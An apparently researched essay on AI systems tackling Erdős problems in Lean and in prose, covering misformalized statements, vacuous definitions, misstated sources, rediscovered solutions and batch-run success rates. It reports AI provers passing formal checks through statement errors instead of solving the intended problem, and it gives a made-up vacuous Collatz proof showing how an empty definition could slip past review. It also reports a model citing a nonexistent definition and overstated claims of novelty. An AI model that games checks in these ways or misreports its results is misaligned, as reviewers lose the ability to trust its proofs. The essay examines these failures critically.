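The test is demanding because every run of n consecutive terms has to be as well spread as the first n, as Chung and Graham (2016) explain. The problem was already solved when Aristotle tried it. Chung and Graham prove the conjecture in that paper, and the Erdős Problems entry reproduced in *Problem #480* credits them with a proof as early as 1984. They also found the best possible constant, about 0.394 in place of 1/√5 (about 0.447).

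According to Alexeev, the Lean statement said `m ≠ 0` where it should have said `n ≠ 0`. If n is 0, you are comparing a term with itself. On paper nobody would consider this case, because the right-hand side would be 1/0. In Lean, division has to return something for every input, so Mathlib defines division by 0 to give 0, which Lean users call a junk value. This doesn't lead to contradictions, because theorems such as a/a = 1 require a to be nonzero, but it can give a meaning to a formula that has none on paper.

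When n = 0, the inequality above becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true for every m. For any sequence, the pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on all qualify. There are infinitely many of these pairs, so this form of Newman's conjecture has a one-line proof.

Alexeev, however, writes that Aristotle found a *counterexample*. The mathematical physicist John Baez writes that it found a trivial proof by exploiting a formalization error. Neither of them quotes the Lean statement Aristotle was working on, or its output. A January 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480* contains two theorems, both with `m ≠ 0` and neither excluding n = 0, but the slip doesn't give a free proof of either:

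| Version | Inequality | With n = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The conjecture, with `n ≠ 0` missing | \|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ\| ≤ 1/(√5·n) | 0 ≤ 0, true for every m |
| Main theorem, January 2026 | \|xₘ₊ₙ − xₙ\| ≤ 1/(√5·n) | true only if xₘ = x₀ |
| Theorem on the best constant C, January 2026 | \|xₙ₊ₘ − xₘ\| < 1/((C − ε)·n) | 0 < 0, never true |

The main theorem and the English comment beside it both subtract xₙ instead of xₘ. That one subscript makes the conjecture easy to prove, even without junk values. If only finitely many pairs satisfied the inequality, then from some position onwards, every term xₙ would be more than 1/(√5·n) away from all later terms. Intervals of length 1/(√5·n) centred on these terms would not overlap, and they would all lie between −1 and 2. But their lengths add up to a multiple of 1/n + 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + …, which grows without limit, so this is impossible. The same argument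 works with any positive constant in place of √5.

The main theorem in the January copy is therefore true, and Aristotle can't have found a counterexample to it. More generally, omitting `n ≠ 0` from a claim that infinitely many pairs exist only adds pairs, which can't make the claim false. For the conjecture itself, Baez's "trivial proof" is a better description than Alexeev's "counterexample". Alexeev may have been using the word loosely, or Aristotle may have refuted a different theorem. For example, if an earlier version of the theorem on the best constant had `≤` instead of `<`, n = 0 would have worked for every C, so there would have been no best constant and the theorem would have been false.

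Baez mentioned Problem 480 while correcting his own mistake. In a post of 7 December 2025, Baez (2025) had discussed claims by another company, Axiom Math, to have solved Problems 124 and 481. He then learned that Harmonic's Aristotle had solved them first. His correction quotes Harmonic's claim, on its news page, that a beta version of Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems, which had been unsolved for decades". Baez lists these as 124, 481 and 480. The sentence he quotes doesn't name any problems, so the claim that Harmonic counted 480 rests on his reading, and he warned that he might not have the full story.

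### Empty definitions

A definition can also be empty from the start, and then even a famous conjecture takes one line. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Here is a worthless proof of it, made up for illustration:

```
def ReachesOne (n : ℕ) : Prop := True

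theorem collatz (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : ReachesOne n := trivial
```

The definition makes `ReachesOne n` true for every n and leaves out the halving and tripling. The theorem still looks right if you read only the last line, and the proof contains no `sorry` and uses no extra axioms. An AI system asked to formalize and prove a conjecture could make the same error in a less obvious form, with the faulty definition among hundreds of sound ones.

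There is no known case from 2024 of an AI-written Lean proof of a famous conjecture that relied on empty definitions. The closest documented case is the definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, which was accidentally empty. A person probably wrote it, since contributors wrote the early entries in Formal Conjectures by hand.

Lean users were discussing the risk within days of the repository's release. In the thread Firsching opened for the repository (*Discussion*, 2025), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich reported that Anthropic's Claude had written a nearly correct Lean statement of the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which predicts how often polynomials take prime values, in about 15 seconds. Buzzard replied that he "would never trust AI to state definitions and conjectures". He argued that everything needs such careful human checking that it isn't entirely clear you gain anything. Kontorovich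 agreed that nobody should trust the output, but he found editing a statement much easier than writing one.

Kontorovich then tried Google's Gemini on a theorem about Ramanujan's tau function. Gemini repeatedly cited a Mathlib definition of the function that did not exist, and gave broken links to it. This error is fairly safe because Lean rejects a file that uses an undefined name. If Gemini had instead written a wrong but grammatical definition of tau, Lean would have accepted it.

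## Does a proof count when the problem itself was misstated?

In Problems 1054, 274 and 944, the error was in the Lean translation of a sound English statement. But an exact translation can also produce an easy problem if the English statement is flawed. *Formal Conjectures* uses the term "implicit convention" for a condition that an underspecified source leaves unstated, and it divides source errors into two types. A reporting error occurs when somebody repeats a problem from an earlier source incorrectly, usually through a typo. A mathematical error is a genuine mistake in the source, or wording that clearly isn't what the author meant. Of the 291 misformalizations that the maintainers have fixed, 23 were implicit conventions, 15 were reporting errors and one, Problem 728, was a mathematical error.

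A small omission can make a formal statement false. One entry comes from a list of open problems by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green. He asks whether, given two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, some element of A plus some element of B must be composite. Green assumes that N is large but doesn't say so. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards, which made it false. When N = 1, both sets are {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

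### A one-line answer to Problem 728

Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus posed Problem 728 in 1975. It concerns factorials, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a!·b! always divides n!, because n!/(a!·b!) is a binomial coefficient. The problem is about letting a + b exceed n, with the factorial of the excess as compensation. As it stood on the Erdős Problems site, it asked whether, for positive constants ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

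- a and b are both larger than εn,
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
- a + b > n + C log n.

For example, when a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the excess is 2, and 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440. When a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, the excess is also 2, but 6!·4! = 17,280 doesn't divide 8!·2! = 80,640.

If a = n, the excess a + b − n equals b, so a!·b! and n!·(a + b − n)! both equal n!·b!, and every number divides itself. Nothing limits b, so the excess can be as large as you like. For example, if C = 10 and a = b = n = 100, both products are 100!·100!, and a + b = 200 exceeds 100 + 10 log 100, which is about 146.

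This settles the question for every ε below 1. The Lean statement, like the text it was copied from, also allows larger ε, but those cases are no harder. When n = 1, log n = 0 and C has no effect. Then a = m and b = m + 1 work for every m, because (2m)!/(m!·(m + 1)!) is a Catalan number, which is always a whole number. Choosing m larger than ε completes the proof.

The maintainers' correction left the first two conditions in the list alone. In the simplified Lean below, `Allowed ε a b n` stands for those two conditions, together with the requirement that n is positive:

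```
-- before
∀ ε > 0, ∀ C > 0, ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  Allowed ε a b n ∧ n + C * log n < a + b

-- after
∀ᶠ ε in 𝓝[>] 0, ∀ C > 0, ∀ C' > C, ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  Allowed ε a b n ∧ n + C * log n < a + b ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n
```

The expression `∀ᶠ ε in 𝓝[>] 0` means "for every sufficiently small positive ε". The other change is the upper bound at the end, which keeps the excess of a + b over n between C log n and C' log n. With a = n, the excess is b, so b would have to be more than εn and less than C' log n. Since εn grows much faster than log n, only small values of n could satisfy both, and if C' is small enough none do. The upper bound is also why ε is kept small. If ε were above 1/2, a + b would exceed n by at least a fixed fraction of n, which violates the upper bound once n is large.

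The order of the quantifiers also matters. The corrected statement fixes ε before C and C'. If a solver could choose ε last, a = n would work again. Given C and C', the solver could choose n large enough that some whole number b lies between C log n and C' log n, and then take ε smaller than b/n.

Another way to exclude the trivial solutions is to cap a and b at (1 − ε)n. This rules out a = n directly and needs no upper bound on the excess. The two repairs give different problems, though one theorem turned out to resolve both.

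### The proof of January 2026

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2025), a readable version of the Lean proof, recounts the history of that theorem. (Its date, January 2025, is a slip for January 2026.) On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, based on an informal argument he had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on the site was vague at the time, and Barreto had settled one reading of it. People in the discussion thread pointed out the vagueness, worked out which version they thought Erdős had meant, and agreed to count Barreto's result as partial.

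The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version now identified in the thread, and the model answered that it could. Barreto ran Aristotle on the new argument and had a formal proof on 6 January. People believed that a human observation had prompted the second attempt until Barreto explained that it hadn't.

The theorem is that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples a, b, n satisfy the divisibility condition, with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and an excess between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The proof is much longer than "set a = n", but the idea is accessible. Let k be the excess, and let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. Cancelling factorials then reduces the problem to finding m such that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m".

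This can be checked by addition, because Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In the failed example above, m = 4 and k = 2, and "6 choose 2" is 15, which is divisible by 3. But 4 is written as 11 in base 3, and 11 + 11 = 22 needs no carry, so 3 doesn't divide "8 choose 4", which is 70. With m = 3, "5 choose 2" is 10, and adding 3 to itself produces carries in both base 2 and base 5, so 10 divides "6 choose 3", which is 20.

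The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries in every base p, while none of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. For primes above 2k, the carries occur automatically. For smaller primes, a typical m has far more carries than needed, because a good share of its digits (about half, for larger primes) are big enough to force one. Counting the numbers between M and 2M that fail for at least one prime shows that, when M is large, some numbers remain.

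Sothanaphan connects this to earlier work. In 1968 Erdős posed a journal problem about the stronger condition that a!·b! divides n!, under which a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n. In 2015 Carl Pomerance proved that, for each fixed k, n + k divides "2n choose n" for almost all n, using the same idea that digits behave as if they were random. KoishiChan, a forum participant who had found earlier solutions to several problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for an earlier solution to this one and found none.

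On 11 January, Pomerance replied to a query from the forum that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument. He then did so in a short note, with slightly stronger bounds than those Sothanaphan extracts from the AI's proof. Tao wrote that the AI's solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording allowed trivial solutions. That seems right, and it makes being first less significant, because an expert had already published nearly sufficient methods but had no well-posed version of the question to apply them to.

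### Conditions that experts leave out

Problem 56 is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N so that no k + 1 of them are pairwise coprime (no two of the k + 1 share a factor larger than 1). The numbers divisible by at least one of the first k primes qualify, because among any k + 1 of them, two must share one of those primes. Erdős conjectured that no larger set exists. A published counterexample has k = 212. Aristotle also found a tiny counterexample, because the formal statement was missing a hypothesis.

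*Problem #56*, Open-access mathematical research insights' copy of the site's entry, begins by requiring N to be at least the k-th prime. This is almost certainly the missing hypothesis. Without it, k = 2 and N = 2 give a counterexample. The only multiple of 2 or 3 up to 2 is 2, so Erdős's set has one element. The set {1, 2} is larger, and it qualifies because it doesn't contain three numbers to compare.

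Logically, the tiny counterexample is no different from the published one. After their disproof, Ahlswede and Khachatrian showed in *Maximal sets of numbers not containing k + 1 pairwise coprime integers* that the conjecture holds for every k once N is large enough. Adding "for sufficiently large N" to the statement would therefore rule out both counterexamples. They differ in what experts believed beforehand. Experts had excluded tiny N without saying so, whereas the example with k = 212 disproved something that Erdős had conjectured repeatedly.

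The entry has other loose wording. It says "relatively prime" where Ahlswede and Khachatrian write "pairwise coprimes", and a literal reader might take it to mean only that no factor is common to all k + 1 numbers. The example in the text excludes that reading, since 2, 3 and 4 are each a multiple of 2 or 3 and have no factor common to all three. The Lean file, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 56*, also has two contradictory comments. One says that a set with a single element has the required property for every nonzero k, and the next says that no non-empty set has it for k = 1. Lean ignores comments, so the contradiction doesn't affect the theorem, but it could mislead a reviewer.

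Problem 978 needed several rounds of repair. It is about polynomials f with whole-number coefficients that don't factor, such as n⁴ + 2. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, cube-free if no cube does, and so on for higher powers. Erdős proved in 1953 that, if f has degree k > 2 and k isn't a power of two, f(n) is free of (k − 1)-th powers for infinitely many n. The problem is whether the same holds for (k − 2)-th powers. *Formal Conjectures* reports that repeated attempts to write this in Lean led the site to add three conditions:

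- *The degree k is larger than 3.* For k = 3, the question would be whether f(n) is free of first powers, meaning that no prime divides it. Then f(n) has to be 1 or −1, which happens for only finitely many n.
- *No prime p has p^(k−2) dividing every value of f.* Consider n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8, which has degree 5 and doesn't factor. A product of five consecutive numbers is always divisible by 8, so every value of this polynomial is divisible by 2³, and none is cube-free.
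- *The degree k is not a power of two.* This condition belongs to the 1953 theorem, because a polynomial with no common factor in its coefficients can have all its values divisible by a (k − 1)-th power only when k is a power of two.

The last condition in the new question is unnecessary, since the second already removes every polynomial with a problematic fixed divisor. It also excludes the problem's own example. The copy of the site's entry in Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #978* excludes degrees that are powers of two, but the example it introduces with "in particular" is whether n⁴ + 2, which has degree 4, is squarefree infinitely often.

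*Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdös, 1953) states only once, in its opening lines, that the coefficients have no common factor and that the leading one is positive. A theorem copied from the middle of the paper therefore lacks both conditions. The first doesn't need to be stated in Lean, because Mathlib counts a polynomial such as 2n² + 2 as one that factors. The second was missing from a March 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* but had been added by May. Its omission makes no mathematical difference, since f and −f have the same divisors.

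### A symbol that changed between 1968 and 1969

Problem 918 is about colouring infinite graphs so that joined vertices have different colours. The size of the set of natural numbers is written ℵ₀, and the next two infinite sizes are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The problem is whether some graph with ℵ₂ vertices needs ℵ₂ colours even though every part of it with ℵ₁ vertices needs at most ℵ₀.

In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal wrote the condition as every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices needing "at most ℵ₀" colours. Erdős left out "at most" in a paper of his own a year later. A draft Lean version followed the later wording and required exactly ℵ₀ colours, which is impossible for any graph with at least ℵ₁ vertices. If a graph met this condition, any ℵ₁ of its vertices could be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. A set of size ℵ₁ can't be split into ℵ₀ countable sets, so at least one colour would cover ℵ₁ vertices. No two vertices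 of that colour are joined, so together they form a subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices that needs only one colour. The 1968 wording allows this, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

*Formal Conjectures* credits commenters on the site and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's own proving system, with finding such trivial solutions. Their solutions were to slightly different problems, because the sources also disagree about the meaning of "subgraph". An ordinary subgraph may leave out edges as well as vertices, while an induced subgraph keeps every edge between the vertices it keeps. The commenters' solution was for ordinary subgraphs, which are even easier because you can delete all the edges. AlphaProof's was for induced subgraphs, which is what the 1968 paper specifies.

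The same word caused trouble in Problem 128, where the site had "subgraph" but Erdős's 1993 paper has "induced subgraph". *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an implicit convention but says it could be a reporting error. You have to find the original paper to decide which it is.

### The literal problem and the intended one

If a question means what its words say, then a machine's answer to the question as worded counts. Bloom granted this much about Problem 124 in the discussion archived by the Lean community (2025). Sticking to the wording also stops people from changing the question after a machine has answered it. That is a fair worry about Problem 728, because the forum agreed on its version only after Barreto had announced a proof.

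But literalism gives an absurd result for Problem 728. The answer to the question as worded was always yes, because one can take a = n. Barreto's proof of 6 January would then be needlessly long. It is also hard to believe that Erdős and three other experts meant to ask whether n!·b! divides itself, whereas there was at least some evidence that Erdős meant the easy version of Problem 124. Literalism also requires a single wording, and Problem 918 has two. The 1969 wording has an answer that fits in a paragraph, while *Formal Conjectures* lists the 1968 wording as open.

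The forum took the opposite view, that what matters is the question Erdős and his co-authors had in mind, so it treated Barreto's first proof as partial and accepted the second. But nobody could say for certain what that question was. Tao carefully wrote that the AI had solved 728 "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it. The note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* is similarly hedged. Such reconstruction is not unusual, since Bloom had to do the same whenever Erdős was ambiguous, according to Quanta Magazine.

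Problem 728 has at least three plausible readings. One puts the excess in a window around log n, as in the corrected Lean statement. Another caps a and b at (1 − ε)n and asks for an excess above C log n. Barreto's theorem answers both. A third, which is how Sothanaphan describes the problem, asks how large the excess can be, and the theorem doesn't answer that. Tao noticed that the same argument allows an excess of up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually outgrows every multiple of log n. Sothanaphan isn't sure whether anyone can improve this substantially. If Erdős wanted the largest possible excess, the problem is still partly open.

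A more relaxed view is that the main gain is a corrected problem, whoever proves it. *Formal Conjectures* leans towards this view, describing misformalizations that start in the source as useful for clarifying the literature. The view also fits Bloom's hope that modern mathematics might clear up the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", since a trivial answer that exposes a misstated problem helps with that. It seems right for Problem 918, where the machine proved nothing of interest about graphs but helped to restore the 1968 question.

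This understates the mathematics done on Problem 728. The people in the thread repaired the question, and the AI systems then proved something no one had written down before. Within a week, AI systems had also solved Problems 729 and 401, which needed only modifications of the same argument, and Pomerance had been prompted to extend his own work. A corrected problem is not always a gain, as the exclusion of n⁴ + 2 from Problem 978 shows.

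None of the three views describes Problem 728 well if it has to be one question with one status. The fairest record lists the versions separately. The answer is yes for the original wording, by taking a = n, and also for the version with the logarithmic window, by Barreto's theorem. The largest possible excess is still unknown. Google DeepMind's entry comes close to such a record. It states the window version in full, notes that the version then on the site was trivial, and records what Barreto and GPT-5.2 proved.

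## Which problems "solved" by AI had already been solved?

For several Erdős problems, someone had published a solution years before an AI system produced one. The AI proofs were correct, but the problems had been wrongly labeled "open". Nobody found an earlier solution to Erdős Problem 728.

A Lean proof can't reveal this mistake. In Formal Conjectures the label is a tag above the theorem, and you can put it on anything. Here is a made-up example:

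```
@[category research open]
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The kernel accepts this because `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value. The tag isn't part of the formal statement, so it has no effect on the check. Comparing a new theorem with everything already proved in Lean wouldn't help much either, because only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean, as Feng and colleagues point out. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, treats novelty as a separate claim that needs a literature search and expert judgment.

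People make the same mistake without AI. According to Alexeev, soon after the forum on the Erdős Problems site opened, Tao solved Problem 987 and formalized his solution, mostly by hand, unaware that Erdős had already solved the problem. Erdős posed Problem 707 decades after Marshall Hall published a counterexample to it in 1947.

### Problem 481

The problem starts with a list containing only the number 1 and a few rules of the form "multiply by a and add b", where a and b are positive whole numbers. Each step replaces every number in the list with the results of applying all the rules to it. The goal is to prove that if the reciprocals of the multipliers add up to more than 1, some list will contain the same number twice.

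For the rules 2x + 1, 3x + 1 and 4x + 1, the reciprocals of the multipliers add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12. Starting from 1, the first step gives 3, 4 and 5. The second gives 7, 10, 13, 9, 13, 17, 11, 16 and 21, so 13 appears twice. For the rules 2x + 1 and 2x + 2, the reciprocals add up to exactly 1 and no number ever repeats, because one rule gives only odd numbers and the other only even ones.

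According to the copy of the site's entry in *Problem #481*, Erdős and Graham wrote that this problem was surprisingly difficult. They were right to be surprised, because a proof fits in a paragraph. After k steps, each number in the list comes from applying k rules in some order. It is at most 1 + kB times the product of the multipliers used, where B is the largest number that any rule adds. The reciprocals of all the numbers in the list therefore add up to at least Sᵏ/(1 + kB), where S is the sum of the reciprocals of the multipliers. This bound grows exponentially because S is larger than 1. But if the numbers in the list were all different, the total could grow only roughly in proportion to k, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N is about log N and the number of digits in the largest number is roughly proportional to k. So for large k the list must contain a repeat.

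Barreto posted a proof in the problem's comment section around the start of December 2025, shortly after Aristotle's run on Problem 124. According to Alexeev, Barreto then asked Aristotle to translate this proof into Lean and, separately, to prove the result without any help. Aristotle did both. The kernel check gave the same result each time, although Aristotle had a complete argument to work from in only one of the runs.

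Somebody later located a 1982 paper by David Klarner, whom the site's entry now credits with what appears to be the first proof. The entry describes Barreto's proof as essentially the same one, found independently. Unlike with Problem 124, the version solved was not easier than the original. Erdős and Graham's wording also required the smallest number in the list to be large, but Ryan Alweiss noticed that this always holds eventually, because the smallest number grows by at least 1 at every step.

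Aristotle's proof was therefore at best the third. Alexeev writes that multiple other teams later claimed to have solved Problems 124 and 481 autonomously. Axiom Math, whose claims Baez reported and then corrected, was presumably one of them. By then people had publicly discussed proofs of both problems, so a later team also had to show that its system hadn't seen those proofs, which it couldn't do with a Lean file.

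### An answer in Erdős's own paper

Problem 333 is about sums of two numbers from a set B. If every number up to N is such a sum, B needs at least about √N members up to N, because m numbers have only about m²/2 pairwise sums. Erdős and Graham asked whether a much smaller B is always enough when the sums only have to include a set A of density zero, meaning A's share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Erdős and Donald Newman had proved that it is enough when A is the set of squares.

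Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. A few hours later, another user replied that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches and, according to Quanta Magazine, described himself as "someone who has fallen for this twice now". The first time was probably Problem 481.

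Feng and colleagues identify the user as KoishiChan and explain why the correction came so quickly. Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system they were testing, had found the answer in the 1977 paper earlier that month, before another AI system appeared to solve the problem for the first time. They hadn't yet published their results.

The 1977 paper doesn't answer the question explicitly. Its Theorem 2 is about finite sets. If you pick n numbers between 1 and N at random, then almost always any set B whose sums include them all has at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. This follows from a counting argument. A set B with at most √N/2 members has at most N/4 sums, so the chance that all n numbers are among them is at most about 1 in 4ⁿ. There are so few sets B smaller than the theorem's bound that the chance of any of them working is still small.

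Now let n be about N^0.6. For large N, these numbers are a tiny share of those up to N, but they still need a B with at least √N/2 members. Combining such finite sets in blocks that are very far apart gives a single infinite set A. Erdős and Newman mention this last step only as a familiar process, without the details. The answer to Problem 333 is therefore no, and an expert who had Theorem 2 in mind would quickly see this. Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked it, according to the copy of the site's entry in *Problem #333*, although Erdős co-wrote both the theorem and the later question.

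### Old theorems in different words

People had to interpret Problem 1026 before they could solve it. Erdős asked for the largest sum of a monotone subsequence (one that only rises or only falls) of n distinct real numbers, without saying what the answer should depend on. A natural reading is to take positive numbers and ask what share of their total a monotone subsequence can always reach. The sequence 25.1, 25.2, 24.8, 24.9 adds up to 100, and its monotone subsequence with the largest sum is 25.1, 25.2, which makes up just over half of the total.

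Aristotle proved in Lean that the guaranteed share is 1/k when n = k². Jonathan Tidor, Victor Wang and Ben Yang had already proved this in 2016, in a paper mainly about paths in coloured tournaments (networks with a direction on every link). Feng and colleagues list Problem 1026 among the AI-assisted results that people announced as new and later found in the literature.

The result also follows from a theorem that Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, which says that any M distinct numbers contain a monotone subsequence of length at least √M. Suppose the numbers are x₁, …, xₙ, scaled up so that you can treat their sizes as whole numbers. Replace each xᵢ with xᵢ² numbers very close to it, arranged so that no monotone subsequence among them is longer than xᵢ. The new sequence has x₁² + … + xₙ² terms, so it has a monotone subsequence at least as long as the square root of that sum. This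 subsequence uses at most xᵢ terms from the i-th group, and the groups it visits correspond to a monotone subsequence of the original numbers. The sum of that original subsequence is therefore at least

√(x₁² + … + xₙ²) ≥ (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n,

which is 1/k of the total when n = k². For other values of n this bound is true but not always exact. Two numbers always form a monotone sequence, so the guaranteed share for n = 2 is the whole total, while the bound gives only 71 per cent. An earlier proof for square values of n therefore settles what Aristotle proved, but it leaves the exact answer for other n as a further question.

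Problem 897 concerns additive functions, for which f(ab) = f(a) + f(b) whenever a and b have no common factor. Erdős asked whether such a function, if it outgrows every multiple of the logarithm on prime powers, must also make jumps from f(n) to f(n + 1) that outgrow every multiple of log n. Work published by Eduard Wirsing in 1981 anticipated the AI solution. Wirsing approached such questions by restricting the jumps and working out how the function could then behave. This is the contrapositive of Erdős's question, so someone searching for Erdős's wording could easily miss Wirsing's work.

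### How Tao's register counts rediscoveries

In the best-known dispute about novelty, which involved no formal statements, OpenAI employees claimed on X in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Tao and Bloom then clarified that the model had found published results, according to heise's *Creative solution*. The searches were still useful. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to 10 problems and partial solutions to 11 more, by Scientific American's count.

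Tao later started a public register of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It lists an AI solution separately if a later search found an earlier solution in the literature. Scientific American concluded from the register that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature searches. In a passage reproduced by Human Progress, the magazine also reported at least two cases in which a language model had constructed an original proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

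In February 2026, Feng and colleagues, who also used the register, had a longer list, with eight full and two partial solutions that they considered new and autonomous. These vary in how new they are. Barreto, who had a part in four of the eight (205, 401, 728 and 729), stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The solution to Problem 205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's thread.

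Any such count of new solutions is provisional, and corrections mostly lower it, because finding an old paper turns a new solution into a rediscovery. When Tao announced the solution to Problem 728, he noted that people had later found earlier solutions to most of the problems AI had previously solved. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it plausible that even where nobody has located an earlier solution in the literature, someone had already found one and not published it because it seemed unimportant.

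In their experience, mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results this way. They suggest that AI does so often with Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. Problem 481 fits this explanation well. Problem 1026 also fits, since the old result was in a paper about something else.

### Telling a found proof from a derived one

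An AI system can produce a known proof by finding it in a paper and reporting it, by deriving it independently, or by reproducing it from training data without citing the source. Feng and colleagues call the last "subconscious plagiarism". It is hard to detect because the output can look exactly like an independent derivation.

A log of the system's reasoning can show whether it opened or cited the earlier paper. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs for this before counting any of its solutions as independent rediscoveries. But they acknowledge that even when the log shows no sign of the paper, the solution may have been in the training data, directly or through an intermediate source. A Lean proof is even less informative, because it names the Mathlib theorems it uses but doesn't have to cite the paper where the idea first appeared.

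Comparing an AI's proof with the published one can help show whether the AI copied it, mainly when the two differ. The AI's proof for Problem 281 is different from the published one, which is fairly good evidence that the system didn't copy it. Matching proofs are much weaker evidence of copying, especially for an easy problem with one natural solution. Barreto's proof of Problem 481 is essentially Klarner's, though he didn't know about Klarner's. Aristotle could also have found the same argument independently, or it could have learned it in training.

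Problem 281 also shows that "new" can mean different things. Feng and colleagues say the AI's work on it turned out to be redundant with the literature, but they list it in their table of novel results. Both descriptions make sense if the answer was already known but the proof was new. Saying that an AI solved an open problem implies that the answer wasn't known, so a new proof of a known answer doesn't count.

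The strongest evidence would come from the training data. TongKe Xue had asked in Nguyễn's thread how close Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 was to anything in that data. He later explained that the system might have become better at constructing proofs, or it might have had more known mathematics to draw on. Xue considered either one an impressive feat of engineering, but only the first would suggest that the system could handle a problem whose solution nobody has written down. Outsiders can't check which it was without the training data. Using a model with an earlier training cutoff wouldn't help with a solution as old as Klarner's, because the paper predates every language model by decades.

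## What happened when AI systems were run on hundreds of problems at once?

People who announce that an AI system has solved an Erdős problem rarely say how many other problems the system tried. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind Epoch AI's benchmark.

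Tao's register doesn't show how often AI systems succeed, because nobody has to record a failed attempt. Jiang and colleagues counted about 60 entries in it for AI systems working more or less alone, in data up to 30 June 2026. Two Google DeepMind teams have published the number of attempts as well as the successes. One ran Aletheia on 700 problems written in ordinary mathematical language, and the other ran AlphaProof Nexus on 845 statements written in Lean.

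### From 700 problems to 13 solutions

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia the 700 problems then marked open on the Erdős Problems site. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language and includes a verifier that reads them, also in ordinary language, and tries to filter out the wrong ones. The team then narrowed down the results:

1. The verifier passed 212 of the 700 responses as possibly correct. The team didn't have enough people to grade the other 488.
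2. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, went through the 212 quickly and left 27 for closer study.
3. Specialists on the team checked the 27, and asked outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

Twelve of the 212 responses were impossible to grade, for example because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 solved the problem that Erdős meant. Since just 27 responses reached the specialists, at least 36 of the 63 must have been rejected in the quick pass, presumably because they obviously answered the wrong question.

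The remaining 50 correct solutions proved something other than the intended problem, often something trivial. Some of the problems were misstated or incomplete on the site or in Erdős's papers. More often, Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom lays out on the site. For example, the "convolution" of two functions at n can mean the sum of f(a)·g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, or over all pairs with a·b = n. "Complete" is ambiguous too. A strongly complete sequence stays complete whichever finite set of terms you remove. The powers of 2 are complete but not strongly complete, because without the 1 every sum is even. A question about strong completeness can therefore become much easier if you read it as ordinary completeness.

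So an AI system can solve the wrong problem even when Lean isn't involved. In Problems 1054 and 944, a person or program had put the wrong interpretation into the Lean statement before the proving system started. Aletheia worked from the English and chose the wrong interpretation itself. Giving it the site's definitions would probably have prevented many of the 50 errors, though not those that came from Erdős's papers.

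One of those was Problem 75, whose solution was far from trivial. The problem is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours but in which, for every ε > 0, any large enough set of n vertices includes more than n^(1−ε) with no edges between them. Erdős also suggested a stronger version, in which these unconnected vertices make up at least a fixed fraction of the n. Aletheia answered the first version using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another of Google DeepMind's internal models answered the stronger one, but the team had to repair a step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which is that no size of infinity lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers.

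The second model's graph has a vertex for each pair (x, y) from a very large ordered set, with x before y, and an edge from each (x, y) to each (y, z). Given n of these vertices, we can flip a coin for each element that appears in them and keep each pair (x, y) where x lands heads and y lands tails. No edge can connect two kept pairs, because their shared element would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of being kept, so some outcome of the coin flips keeps at least n/4 pairs.

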